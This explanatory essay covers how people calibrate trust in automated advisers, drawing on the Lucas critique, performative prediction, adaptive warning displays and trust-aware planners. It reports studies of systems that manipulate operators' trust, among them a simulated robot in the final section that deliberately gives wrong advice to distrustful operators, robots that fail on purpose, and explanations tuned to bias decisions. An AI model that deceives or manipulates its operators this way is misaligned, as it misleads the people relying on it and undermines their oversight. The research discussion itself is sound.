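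Sometimes nobody can see the outcomes that matter. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker can use a map to find out which of two mountain paths is shorter, but cannot know beforehand which one will lead to an injury. People who cannot check whether a system is right rely on cues such as its performance, its communication and the course of the interaction, according to *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). When performance is hard to see, much of the remaining evidence comes from how the system presents itself, which is what people need to check.

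Calibration fails in a different way when the reporting rule depends on the operator's trust. The operator correctly learns what "sure" means and acts on it, but doing so changes their trust, which changes when the system reports "sure". What the operator learned is then no longer accurate.

### Why the change is hard to notice

An operator who relies on 20 "sure" tasks should see about 18 successes if the label is 90% accurate, and about 15 if the label has become uninformative and only 75% of those tasks succeed. A 90% label yields 15 or fewer successes about 4% of the time, so a count of 15 suggests a change but doesn't prove one. An uninformative label yields 16 or more about 41% of the time, so an operator who waited for a count of 15 would often miss a real change. Fifty tasks make a better test, because a count of 41 or fewer would occur 6% of the time with the 90% label and 91% of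 the time with the uninformative one. But an operator who relied on the uninformative label for 50 tasks would lose 250 points compared with working by hand.

Trust may change too slowly even for that. At the slow learning rate of 0.03 from Strickland and colleagues' model, ignoring its fast rate, trust in "sure" would start at 90 and on average drop below 80 only after 37 tasks. The operator would then switch to manual work and stop seeing outcomes.

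The labels themselves offer a quicker clue. When "sure" appears on half of all tasks, ten in a row should happen by chance only about once in a thousand runs of ten. But a long run of "sure" might also mean that the tasks have become easier, and the operator can tell which only from outcomes. A milder response would be even harder to spot. If the system relabelled only half of its "unsure" tasks, "sure" would cover 75% of tasks and be right on 80% of them, the same rate the operator achieves by hand. Both labels would still appear, but the operator would gain nothing by relying on them.

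An operator who does detect the fall from 90% to 75% will probably conclude, wrongly, that the system has developed a fault. A technician who tests it will find that it gets 75% of tasks right, as it always has.

### Constant exaggeration

By contrast, another system might display percentages that are always exaggerated. It shows "99%" on tasks where it is right 90% of the time and "85%" on tasks where it is right 60% of the time. An operator who believed these percentages would rely on the system for every task and average 75, but one who watched the outcomes would learn how often the system was right at each displayed percentage and average 85 again.

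People can do this. Lee and See cite a study by Riley (1994) where people relied on faulty automation when they already knew about the fault, and participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for confidence signals that were too high, too low or even reversed. Discounting works as long as the system labels different cases differently. A system that always displayed "sure" would be constant too, but its operator could learn only that "sure" means 75%, and could never do better than 80.

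The ten-point loss from 85 to 75 therefore has two parts. Five points are lost because the operator is misled, and the operator can recover these by learning. The other five are lost because the label no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones, which learning cannot fix. This second loss can be the larger one. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) measured the loss from a language model's distorted confidence reports and attributed 71% of it to missing information.

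When a system's reports change with how the operator uses it, what the operator learns about the system holds only for the way they were using it at the time. If the system always exaggerated to the same degree, what they learned would still hold when they used it differently.

### Could the operator learn the response?

Calibration is still possible when reports respond to the operator in a regular way, because a regular response is itself a stable pattern. "After a refusal, 'sure' means 75%" is no harder to state than "'99%' means 90%", and an operator who knows it knows the true reporting rule. The operator could still learn this rule by watching, but it is more complicated than a fixed one, and estimating it demands a lot of them.

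To learn how the reports respond to them, operators would have to record their own refusals alongside the labels and outcomes. They would also have to rely on the system at times when it looks unwise, because otherwise they would never see how reliable the labels are in those conditions. In the example, the operator loses 5 points on each such test of an empty "sure" and 20 on each test of an "unsure". The response must also be simple. If it depended on ten yes-or-no signs, such as a pause before accepting or a glance at the manual controls, there would be 1,024 combinations, and at 50 outcomes for each the operator would need more than 50,000 tasks. Finally, the response must stay the same while the operator studies it, even as the operator becomes visibly more wary.

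How long the system's response lasts also matters. Suppose that after each refusal it displays "sure" for only a limited number of tasks, then returns to informative labels unless the operator has refused again.

| Tasks labelled "sure" after each refusal | Average from relying on every "sure" | Average by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 80 |
| 1 | 81.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 79 | 80 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 80 |
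| All later tasks | 75 | 80 |

In the second row, an operator who understands the response and judges each task on its own merits will decline the empty "sure" because 75 is less than 80. That refusal makes the next label empty too, so the operator ends up doing everything by hand. A naive operator who relies on every "sure" does better, earning 81.7. To do as well, the better-informed operator has to plan around the reporting rule, relying on an empty "sure" now, even though it is the worse choice for that task, to get informative labels back.

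Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, studied this sort of situation. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action, while the other side may react to everything the learner has done so far. If those reactions depend only on the last few actions, the learner can hold one action for a block of rounds longer than the other side's memory, average the results, and compare blocks. They proved that over time this does nearly as well as the best single action would have done. An operator could likewise rely on every "sure" for several hundred tasks, then compare the average with 80. It takes roughly 300 tasks to estimate an average of 75 to within five points either way.

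No learner can guarantee success against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses an opponent whose later moves all depend on the learner's first choice, so by the time the learner discovers that the choice was bad, it can't be undone. The original "sure" example is like this, since one refusal determines every later label.

Hindsight also misleads in such cases. Imagine a system that fixes its reporting rule on the first task, always giving informative labels afterwards if the operator accepts and always reporting "sure" if the operator declines. An operator who declined and then worked by hand could look back over a thousand labels and correctly conclude that, given those labels, manual work was best. Yet accepting on the first task would have earned the operator five points more per task afterwards. Arora and colleagues make this point about regret, the standard measure of how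 much worse a learner did than the best fixed action. The usual definition holds the other side's past reactions fixed, so a learner can have zero regret despite having lost a great deal.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had a related problem when they used past statistics to plan new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised models that estimate how people behave and then assume they will behave the same way under a different policy. People decide partly based on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the model treats as fixed.

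One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. In Lucas's model, a seller whose price goes up can't tell at once whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. Unexpected inflation therefore fools sellers into producing more:

output above trend = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician with many years of such data will find a dependable relation between inflation and output. But if a government adopts 4% inflation permanently, people come to expect 4% and output returns to trend. The effect of expectations can be large. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could increase the capital firms want by about seven times as much if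 they know it is brief as if they believe it is permanent, or about 4.5 times as much on more realistic assumptions.

The operator is in the same position as the government in Lucas's argument, and the accuracy of "sure" corresponds to the Phillips curve. Lucas wrote the parameters describing people's behaviour as θ(λ), where λ stands for the policy. Here λ is the operator's way of relying on the system and θ is the accuracy of "sure". For an operator who never declines tasks, θ is 90%, and for one who has declined tasks, it is 75%. The operator has measured the accuracy of "sure" correctly, but the measurement stops holding when the operator uses it to decide which tasks to decline.

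Lucas accepted that economic forecasters did well over short periods by continually adjusting their models to recent errors. He likened this method to exponential smoothing, which gives older observations less and less weight. The lag equation for trust has the same form. An operator whose trust follows it will track a fall in the reliability of "sure" from 90% to 75% fairly well, but that doesn't show how reliable the label would be if the operator started or stopped declining tasks.

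Lucas assumed that people pursue their own interests and form expectations, and from this he could conclude that any change of policy will change their behaviour. A machine, by contrast, responds to its operator only if someone designed it to or trained it in a way that had this effect. Another difference is that the public in Lucas's examples changes what it produces, whereas the system in the "sure" example performs exactly as before and changes only its labels.

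Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable when a government follows a stable rule that they understand. Operators can apply this idea by settling on one way of using the system and measuring what its reports are worth under that practice. The measurement may be accurate but disappointing, since an operator who settles on relying on every "sure" will learn that it is worth 75.

### Performative prediction

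Machine learning has its own theory of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper describes this effect with a distribution map, D(m), which gives the data that result when an institution uses model m. Model m is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data from D(m), so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data from D(m) is smaller than the error any other model would have on the data resulting from its own use.

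A simplified version of their coin example shows that the stable forecast may not be the best one. In this version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable because it makes the chance of heads 72.2%. A forecast of 75% is slightly miscalibrated, since the chance of heads is then only 72.5%, but it has the smallest average squared error. This is because the higher forecast pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the coin easier to predict.

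Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure. For a single estimate judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition holds if a one-point change in the estimate shifts the data by less than one point. Without such a limit, there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least a half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. With the car that takes bends faster once trust passes 80, a driver's trust would also alternate between 90 and 70 if they fully updated it after each trip.

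The "sure" example has a poor stable point. The operator believes that "sure" means 75%, works by hand and earns 80 points. The belief is correct, so further observation would not change it, and the operator can no longer earn the 85 points that the labels once made possible.

The theory usually treats an institution's model as the learner, and the people it makes predictions about respond. To apply it here, we have to treat a person as the learner and a machine as the one that responds. The theory constrains only the size of the response, not its cause, so it fits a machine that may have no aims of its own better than Lucas's argument does.

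Its treatment of time fits less well. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used, but an operator who relies only on "sure" gets informative labels before the first refusal and uninformative ones afterwards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on earlier models too, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on the whole history in any way.

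The Lucas critique raises the question of whether anyone can predict accurately when predictions change events. A later paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), answers it by proving that a learner can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to them. However, such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if 75% of tasks succeed, an operator who gives every task a 75% chance of success is right on average but does not distinguish one task from another.

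However, the proof does not cover the "sure" example. It applies when predictions affect outcomes but not the information the learner uses to make those predictions. In the "sure" example, the operator's refusals change that information, the labels, but not the outcomes, so a complete log of the system's successes and failures would look the same before and after the first refusal.

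## Displays that adapt in order to correct the operator's trust

In the "sure" example, one refusal made the system's labels useless, but a system could also respond to its operator in a way that makes them more useful. Suppose an operator has stopped reading the labels and relies on the system for every task, which earns 75 points on average. If the system sounds a tone whenever the operator accepts an "unsure" task, and the operator then does the task by hand, the average rises to 85. The tone is responsive presentation, because it depends on what the operator does. But "sure" still means 90% and "unsure" still means 60%, so what the operator learned about the labels remains true.

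A tone on every "unsure" task would have the same effect on this operator, but would also interrupt people who read the labels anyway. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives two reasons why researchers have moved from constant to adaptive displays: monitoring constant information adds to the operator's workload, and adaptation can suit the individual. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on calibrating trust in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Most of the methods they found try to adjust the operator to the system, whereas adaptive methods also change the system to suit the operator. They found no field studies of either kind.

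An adaptive display first estimates how much the operator trusts the system, usually from behaviour, because asking the operator would interrupt the work. It then predicts how each possible message would affect the operator's trust or choices, and shows the one with the best predicted result by a standard the designer has set. The simplest versions skip the prediction and give the same warning whenever trust seems wrong.

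### Trust calibration cues

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested a simple version of this kind. They compare the system's chance of success on a task (P_auto), the operator's chance of success by hand (P_man) and the operator's estimate of the system's chance (P_trust). An operator who hands over a task presumably thinks the system would do it better, so the choice itself shows whether P_trust is above or below P_man. This gives two conditions:

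over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

The program infers the first half of each condition from the operator's choice and estimates the second half from what its designers know about the sensors and the task. When either condition persists, the program shows a short warning, which Okamura and Yamada call a trust calibration cue.

These definitions are narrower than Lee and See's. Suppose an operator succeeds 75% of the time by hand and expects a system to succeed 95% of the time, when it actually succeeds 85% of the time. Their trust is ten points too high, but relying on the system is still the right choice, so no cue appears. The method corrects trust only where a mistake in trust leads to a bad choice.

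Seventy people flew a simulated drone past 24 checkpoints. At each one they either let the drone look for potholes or inspected the road image themselves. The weather changed every eight checkpoints. In good weather the drone was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for people who worked by hand in a preliminary test. In a thunderstorm the drone was right 50% of the time, compared with 79% for people. An indicator always displayed the drone's current reliability. For 32 of the participants, the program also displayed "This choice might not be a good idea" when they made a second poor choice within three checkpoints.

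| Order of weather | Cues | Inspected by hand, first eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People who started in good weather and had only the indicator barely changed their behaviour when the storm cut the drone's reliability to 50%. People who also received cues did half of the inspections by hand. They needed fewer cues as the storm went on, with the warning appearing at 48% of checkpoints 11 to 13 but only 19% of checkpoints 14 to 16. Those who started in the storm responded to the second storm without any cues, so some people could adjust using experience and the indicator.

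In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested four kinds of cue on over-trust alone: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the written warning and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. The inspections were done by 116 people, and cues again changed their choices where a constant indicator had not. Only one of the cued groups was significantly better at detecting potholes than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the indicator failed because people need new evidence before they change what they do, but have to change what they do before they see new evidence, a circle that a cue can break.

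Neither result shows that trust changed. In the experiment with 70 people, the researchers measured choices and detection, not attitudes, and someone might follow a warning without revising their opinion of the drone. The researchers also tested the changes within each group, not the difference between the cued and uncued groups, so the contrast in the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Predicting what a cue will do

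Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, added the missing prediction. Their program estimates the chance that a person will hand over the next task, once assuming that they see a cue and once assuming that they don't. It then compares both figures with the system's chance of success, p:

benefit of the cue = |r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

Here r₀ is the predicted chance of reliance without the cue and r₁ the chance with it. The program shows the cue if the benefit exceeds a threshold. For example, if p is 90% and a cue would raise reliance from 40% to 80%, the gap between p and reliance shrinks from 50 points to 10, and the cue is worth showing. If the cue would raise reliance from 85% to 95%, the gap stays at five points and the program does not show it.

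Participants read distorted characters with help from software that read half of the images correctly, and the cue was the software's confidence. A neural network trained on the choices of 151 people predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. The researchers then gave selective cues to 52 new people. People made worse decisions with fewer cues when the cues appeared at random, but the number of cues made little difference when they were selective. The random-cue figures came from the earlier group, so the comparison was not randomised.

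The formula also sets ideal reliance at 70% for a system that succeeds 70% of the time, even though an operator who succeeds half the time by hand should always use that system. This mattered little here because the software's estimated chances of success clustered near 0% and 100%.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, changed the explanation instead of the timing of a warning. Their participants each answered 30 questions with a simulated AI assistant, saw the correct answer after every question and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

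The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. These are some of the best results for responsive presentation, but participants reported their trust, so the assistant did not have to estimate it.

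### Planning when trust is hidden

A warning can be right for the current task and still have bad effects later, for example by making the operator distrust the system on the next ten tasks. To account for such effects, several research teams use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when something important is hidden, in this case the operator's trust. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state of trust, revises the probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions for their expected results over many steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the planner doesn't need the whole history.

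A POMDP has seven parts, (S, A, O, T, E, R, γ):

- S is the set of possible states, such as high and low trust.
- A is the set of actions, such as showing more or less detail.
- O is the set of observations, such as whether the operator accepts the advice.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s becomes s′ after action a.
- E(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s.
- R is the reward for each step.
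- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

If b(s) is the current probability of state s, then after action a and observation o the new probability is

b′(s′) ∝ E(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts how the action has changed trust, and E corrects the prediction using what the operator did. The symbol ∝ means that the planner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then looks for the policy, a rule from these probabilities to actions, with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on.

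### How much a decision aid should reveal

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used a POMDP to vary a decision aid's transparency (how much information it gave). Participants searched 15 buildings in each of three simulated missions, and half of the buildings contained gunmen. Before entering, they chose heavy armour, which made the search take seven seconds, or light armour, which made it take three. Participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The aid was a robot that surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, it gave only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensors registered, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building as well.

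At low transparency, a well-informed participant would never have accepted a recommendation of light armour. Following it takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour takes 7. Light armour is faster on average only if the chance that the building is empty is above 80%. The extra information could therefore help participants decide which recommendations to accept, even though the robot's overall reliability stayed at 70%.

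The researchers estimated their model from 196 people who used all three levels of transparency. The model has two hidden variables, trust and workload, each either high or low. The researchers inferred trust from whether people accepted the advice, and workload from response time. In the fitted model, people with high trust accept the advice 98% of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. In most situations, people with high trust were most likely to switch to low trust when transparency was high, because the images let them see when the robot was wrong.

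The reward was R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W, where R_T penalised the time lost through poor choices of armour and R_W penalised slow responses. The researchers computed a policy for each of three values of ζ. With ζ = 0.50, the display never used high transparency, because studying the seven thermal images took too long. It mostly chose medium transparency, particularly when the robot recommended light armour and the participant's trust and workload both seemed high. With ζ = 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the thermal images when high trust was very probable.

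When 197 new people used these displays, the results fell between those of fixed low and fixed high transparency. People made the best decisions when they always had the thermal images, and responded faster with less information. The policy with ζ = 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than a fixed medium display, so the designer could choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. A display that switched between levels at random might also produce intermediate results. The researchers didn't test one, so their results don't establish how much of the benefit came from estimating trust.

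### A robot that starts with the bottles

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied the same framework to a robot's actions. A robot and a person cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves for no points. If the robot succeeded with the glass, it earned 3 points, and if it broke the glass, it lost 9, so a person should let the robot try only if they think its chance of success is above 75%. Dropping a bottle lost no points, so even someone who doubted the robot could let it try.

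One robot planned without considering people's trust and moved the glass first because it was worth the most. The other used a model of trust learned from 222 people, and moved the bottles first and the glass last. Neither robot failed. In an online test with 201 participants, people took over moving the glass 31% less often and the can 54% less often with the trust-aware robot than with the other robot, and their teams scored higher. A test with a real robot and 20 people showed the same pattern.

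Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the gain came from reaching for the glass at a better moment. The order of work also exploited a weakness in people's judgement, because they inferred skill with a wine glass from skill with a plastic bottle. That evidence is limited, although the inference happened to be correct in this experiment.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try would now score an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does better if the person distrusts the robot enough to step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a policy that maximised trust scored −1.65 on average and one that maximised the team's reward scored −1.36. The second policy sometimes lowered trust, even by having the robot fail on purpose. Designers therefore can't treat high trust as a substitute for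 good joint performance, which agrees with Lee and See's advice to aim for appropriate trust.

### Learning whose opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use a contextual bandit to calibrate trust without modelling the operator's attitude. A contextual bandit is a learning method that repeatedly receives a description of a situation, picks an option and observes the reward for that option only. Theirs receives the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI, then estimates the best answer. It marks an opinion as one to trust if it agrees with that estimate, and as one not to trust otherwise. They measure miscalibration as the reward the team lost by following the wrong opinions.

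The method reportedly earned 10% to 38% more reward when tested on records of three earlier experiments. In one experiment, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed bowel growths with an AI's help, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each error. They earned 5,979 points over 8,619 diagnoses. The best of three algorithms would have earned about 7,858, raising accuracy from about 85% to 96%. But a different algorithm performed best on each dataset, and one that did well on estimates of criminal risk did worse than people at predicting second dates.

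Nobody has yet used this indicator to make a decision, so the figures show what people could gain by following it, but not whether they would follow it. The indicator also needs prompt and accurate feedback on outcomes, which operators often lack, and it would be another source of advice whose reliability operators had to judge.

### Helpful exaggeration

All of these methods aim to help people use accurate information. A display might also help by giving inaccurate information. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, started from the observation that people changed their answers only about half the time when they received advice. From thousands of such responses they trained a model that first predicts whether a person will react to advice and then how far the person's answer will move. They used it to find a way of distorting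 the advice's confidence that would make people's final answers as accurate as possible:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here A is the log-odds of the original confidence, so α = 1 and β = 0 leave the confidence unchanged. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and one of 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer stays the same.

Participants dated paintings, identified cities, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of an AI's. People who saw the advice with inflated confidence improved more than people who saw it with the original confidence. In a repeat with British participants, the extra improvement was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. On paintings, the advice was about 90% accurate and unaided people were 64% accurate, so almost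 anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped.

Whether an operator's trust is calibrated depends on how they read the display, so their trust can be calibrated even when the displayed confidence is not. Suppose a system is right on 80% of some kind of task and the operator on 75%. A cautious operator who moves every displayed figure a quarter of the way towards 50% will read an accurate "80%" as 72.5% and work by hand. If the system displays "90%" instead, the operator reads it as 80%, which is correct, and relies on the system.

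Another operator takes "90%" literally and so overtrusts the system by ten points. This does no harm on tasks where the operator succeeds 75% of the time by hand, because the system's actual success rate of 80% is still higher. On tasks where the operator succeeds 85% of the time, it leads them to hand over and lose five points, so the same amount of exaggeration cannot suit both operators.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same distortion for everyone, so their display was not responsive in the sense used here. They adapted it to people in general before the experiment began, and participants could in principle have learned to correct for it. But participants were not told whether individual answers were right, so the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last if they learned to do so. The researchers agree that their method can mislead people and say it is not ready for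 practical use.

### Objections

Adaptive displays correct trust towards a target the designer picks. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions in production could use the same method but reward reliance instead of correct decisions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that explanations adjusted with a model of human behaviour improved joint decisions in most tasks, but that the same kind of model could also produce explanations that made people's decisions more biased against a protected group. People generally noticed nothing wrong with the altered explanations.

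Designers of fixed displays also make choices, such as when the amber lamp comes on, but every driver sees the same lamp, so drivers can compare what they saw. For a similar check on an adaptive display, the designer would have to publish the target, including figures such as ζ, and let an outsider run the same tasks with a trusting operator and a doubtful one to see what each is shown.

The estimate of trust may also be wrong. In Akash and colleagues' model, a new participant has an 87% chance of high trust. If they reject the first recommendation, that probability falls to 13% (ignoring any change in trust beforehand). But they may have rejected it because a thermal image showed a gunman, which is what the images were for. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from how people interacted with the assistant, but none was accurate enough to identify the moments of high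 and low trust.

Even a good detector of overtrust can give many false alarms when overtrust is rare. If an operator overtrusts a system on 10% of tasks, and the detector catches 90% of those cases but also flags 10% of the others, half of its warnings will be mistaken. The harm from a mistaken warning depends on the message. An unnecessary pause wastes a few seconds, but an unnecessary list of reasons against a correct diagnosis might change the doctor's mind. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting adaptive displays to messages that would be true and harmless for any operator.

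The objection most relevant to calibration is that the operator's evidence now depends on the system's model of the operator. Counting the pothole cues would be as misleading as counting the camera warnings for inattentive drivers, since both depend on what the person does. A doctor who receives reasons against a diagnosis might conclude that the assistant is unsure, when in fact it gave them because of the trust rating the doctor entered a minute earlier.

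The model can also go out of date as people get used to the display. Srinivasan and Thomason criticise an earlier bandit method for assuming that a person's reliance on a given kind of support stays constant, although experience with that support changes their trust. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, then used it to control a display that sometimes changed rapidly from one building to the next.

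The best reply is to adapt only part of the presentation. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant also displayed a confidence figure, which it drew by the same rule whatever the person's trust, and participants saw the correct answer every time. They could check the figure against outcomes even though the explanations varied. The drone's reliability indicator also didn't depend on the operator, so a person could have ignored the cues and calibrated their trust from the indicator alone. But the people who started in good weather with only that indicator were the ones who kept relying on the drone through the storm.

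## Robots that plan around the operator's trust

Designers of adaptive displays aim to change trust. A planner can also change it without being asked, because trust affects what operators do, which affects the score. Chen and colleagues' clumsy simulated robot did this by deliberately failing with the bottles, which brought people's trust closer to its ability. Two other formal studies describe robots whose plans leave people with worse beliefs, though only one of these robots has the same goal as its operator.

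### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person searching buildings for threats. It plans with a POMDP, and its model of trust comes from Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Trust follows a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1:

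trust ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α / (α + β)

Here α represents good experience with the robot and β represents bad experience. In the simulation, each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do.

An operator with α = 50 and β = 100 has an average trust of 33.3%. A success adds 10 to α, which raises average trust to 60/160, or 37.5%. A failure adds 20 to β, which lowers it to 50/170, or 29.4%. Each result changes trust less as the operator gains experience. At α = 150 and β = 300, average trust is again 33.3%, but a success raises it only to 34.8%. In the lag equation for trust, by contrast, a new result always has the same weight. Because failures count double, trust does not settle at the robot's true reliability. If the robot is right 75% of the time, trust tends towards 7.5 / (7.5 + 5), or 60%.

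The model fits most people, but Guo and Yang found some participants whose trust fluctuated widely and others whose trust stayed low throughout. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found all three patterns among 45 people who each searched 100 simulated houses. The model's predictions of their trust ratings were typically off by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

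### Two kinds of distrustful operator

In Guo and colleagues' mission, the team searches 15 sites. The robot scans each site first, then advises the operator whether to put on protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but a threat injures an operator who isn't wearing it. The team loses points for injuries and for time:

| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | −61 | −110 |
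| No threat | −50 | −6 |

Wearing the gear is therefore the better choice when the chance of a threat is above about 47%. The robot and the operator share this score, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

Guo and colleagues consider two models of an operator who follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. In the disuse model, an operator who doesn't follow the advice ignores it and decides from an intelligence report that is less accurate than the robot's scan. In the reverse psychology model, the operator instead does the opposite of what the robot advised.

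Suppose the robot estimates from its scan that the chance of a threat is 80%. On average, the team then loses 58.8 points if the operator wears the gear and 89.2 if not. If the robot honestly recommends the gear to a reverse-psychology operator whose trust is 33.3%, the operator wears it one time in three, and the expected loss is 79 points. If the robot advises against the gear, the operator wears it two times in three, and the expected loss is 69 points, ten fewer. The bad advice will also probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust and makes bad advice work even better at the next site.

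Under this model, very low trust is almost as useful to the team as very high trust, and the worst case is an operator who follows the advice half the time. The planner gives good advice to operators whose trust is well above 50% and bad advice to those below it. It also gives bad advice to some operators whose trust is slightly above 50%, because failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, which makes very low trust quicker to reach.

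Guo and colleagues ran each version of the mission 10,000 times. In half of the versions, they added a reward for gaining trust. The results below are for an accurate robot that has a correct model of its operator's behavior, and an operator whose trust starts at 33%.

| What the operator does with distrusted advice | Reward for gaining trust | Team's average score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
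| The opposite | No | −768 | 22% |
| The opposite | Yes | −833 | 35% |
| Ignores it | No | −711 | 48% |
| Ignores it | Yes | −713 | 48% |

The final trust figures show roughly how often the robot gave bad advice. Honest advice in this mission would be right about 75% of the time, and an operator who saw four failures in 15 would end with trust of about 47%. Final trust of 22% corresponds to about 11 failures. The robot's sensors were just as good in the second case, but it used them to give wrong advice about three times in four.

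The distrustful operator is then fairly well calibrated, with 22% trust in advice that is right about 27% of the time. Another operator, whose trust started at 67%, would mostly get good advice from the same robot and end with about 60% trust. Each operator's record supports their opinion, and neither could learn from that record alone how the robot would have advised the other. Both the system's reliability and its reports of that reliability depend on the operator's trust.

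The robot earns the added reward whenever its advice turns out to be right. The reward is worth 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 1 from the ninth onwards. In the example with an 80% chance of a threat, honest advice is right 80% of the time and bad advice 20%, so the reward increases the value of honest advice relative to bad advice by 18 points at the first site but by less than 4 at the fifth. The reward reduced the bad advice but did not end it, since a final trust of 35% still corresponds to about seven failures. It also left the team 65 points worse off. When trust started at 67%, the reward left the team only three points worse off and raised final trust from 60% to 63%.

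The reward made almost no difference under the disuse model, because the robot already gave honest advice. In this model, an operator who ignores the robot relies on the intelligence report, so bad advice has no effect unless the operator follows it, and then it can only do harm. The planner still assigned a higher value to high trust, because the robot's scan was more accurate than the report. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the report as more accurate, it assigned a higher value to low trust, because the operator would do better without the robot's advice.

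### Do distrustful people do the opposite?

The result therefore depends on one assumption about people, which Guo and colleagues did not test with human participants. If the robot assumes reverse psychology but the operator ignores distrusted advice, the team scores −809, compared with −711 under the right assumption, because bad advice then lowers the operator's trust without gaining anything.

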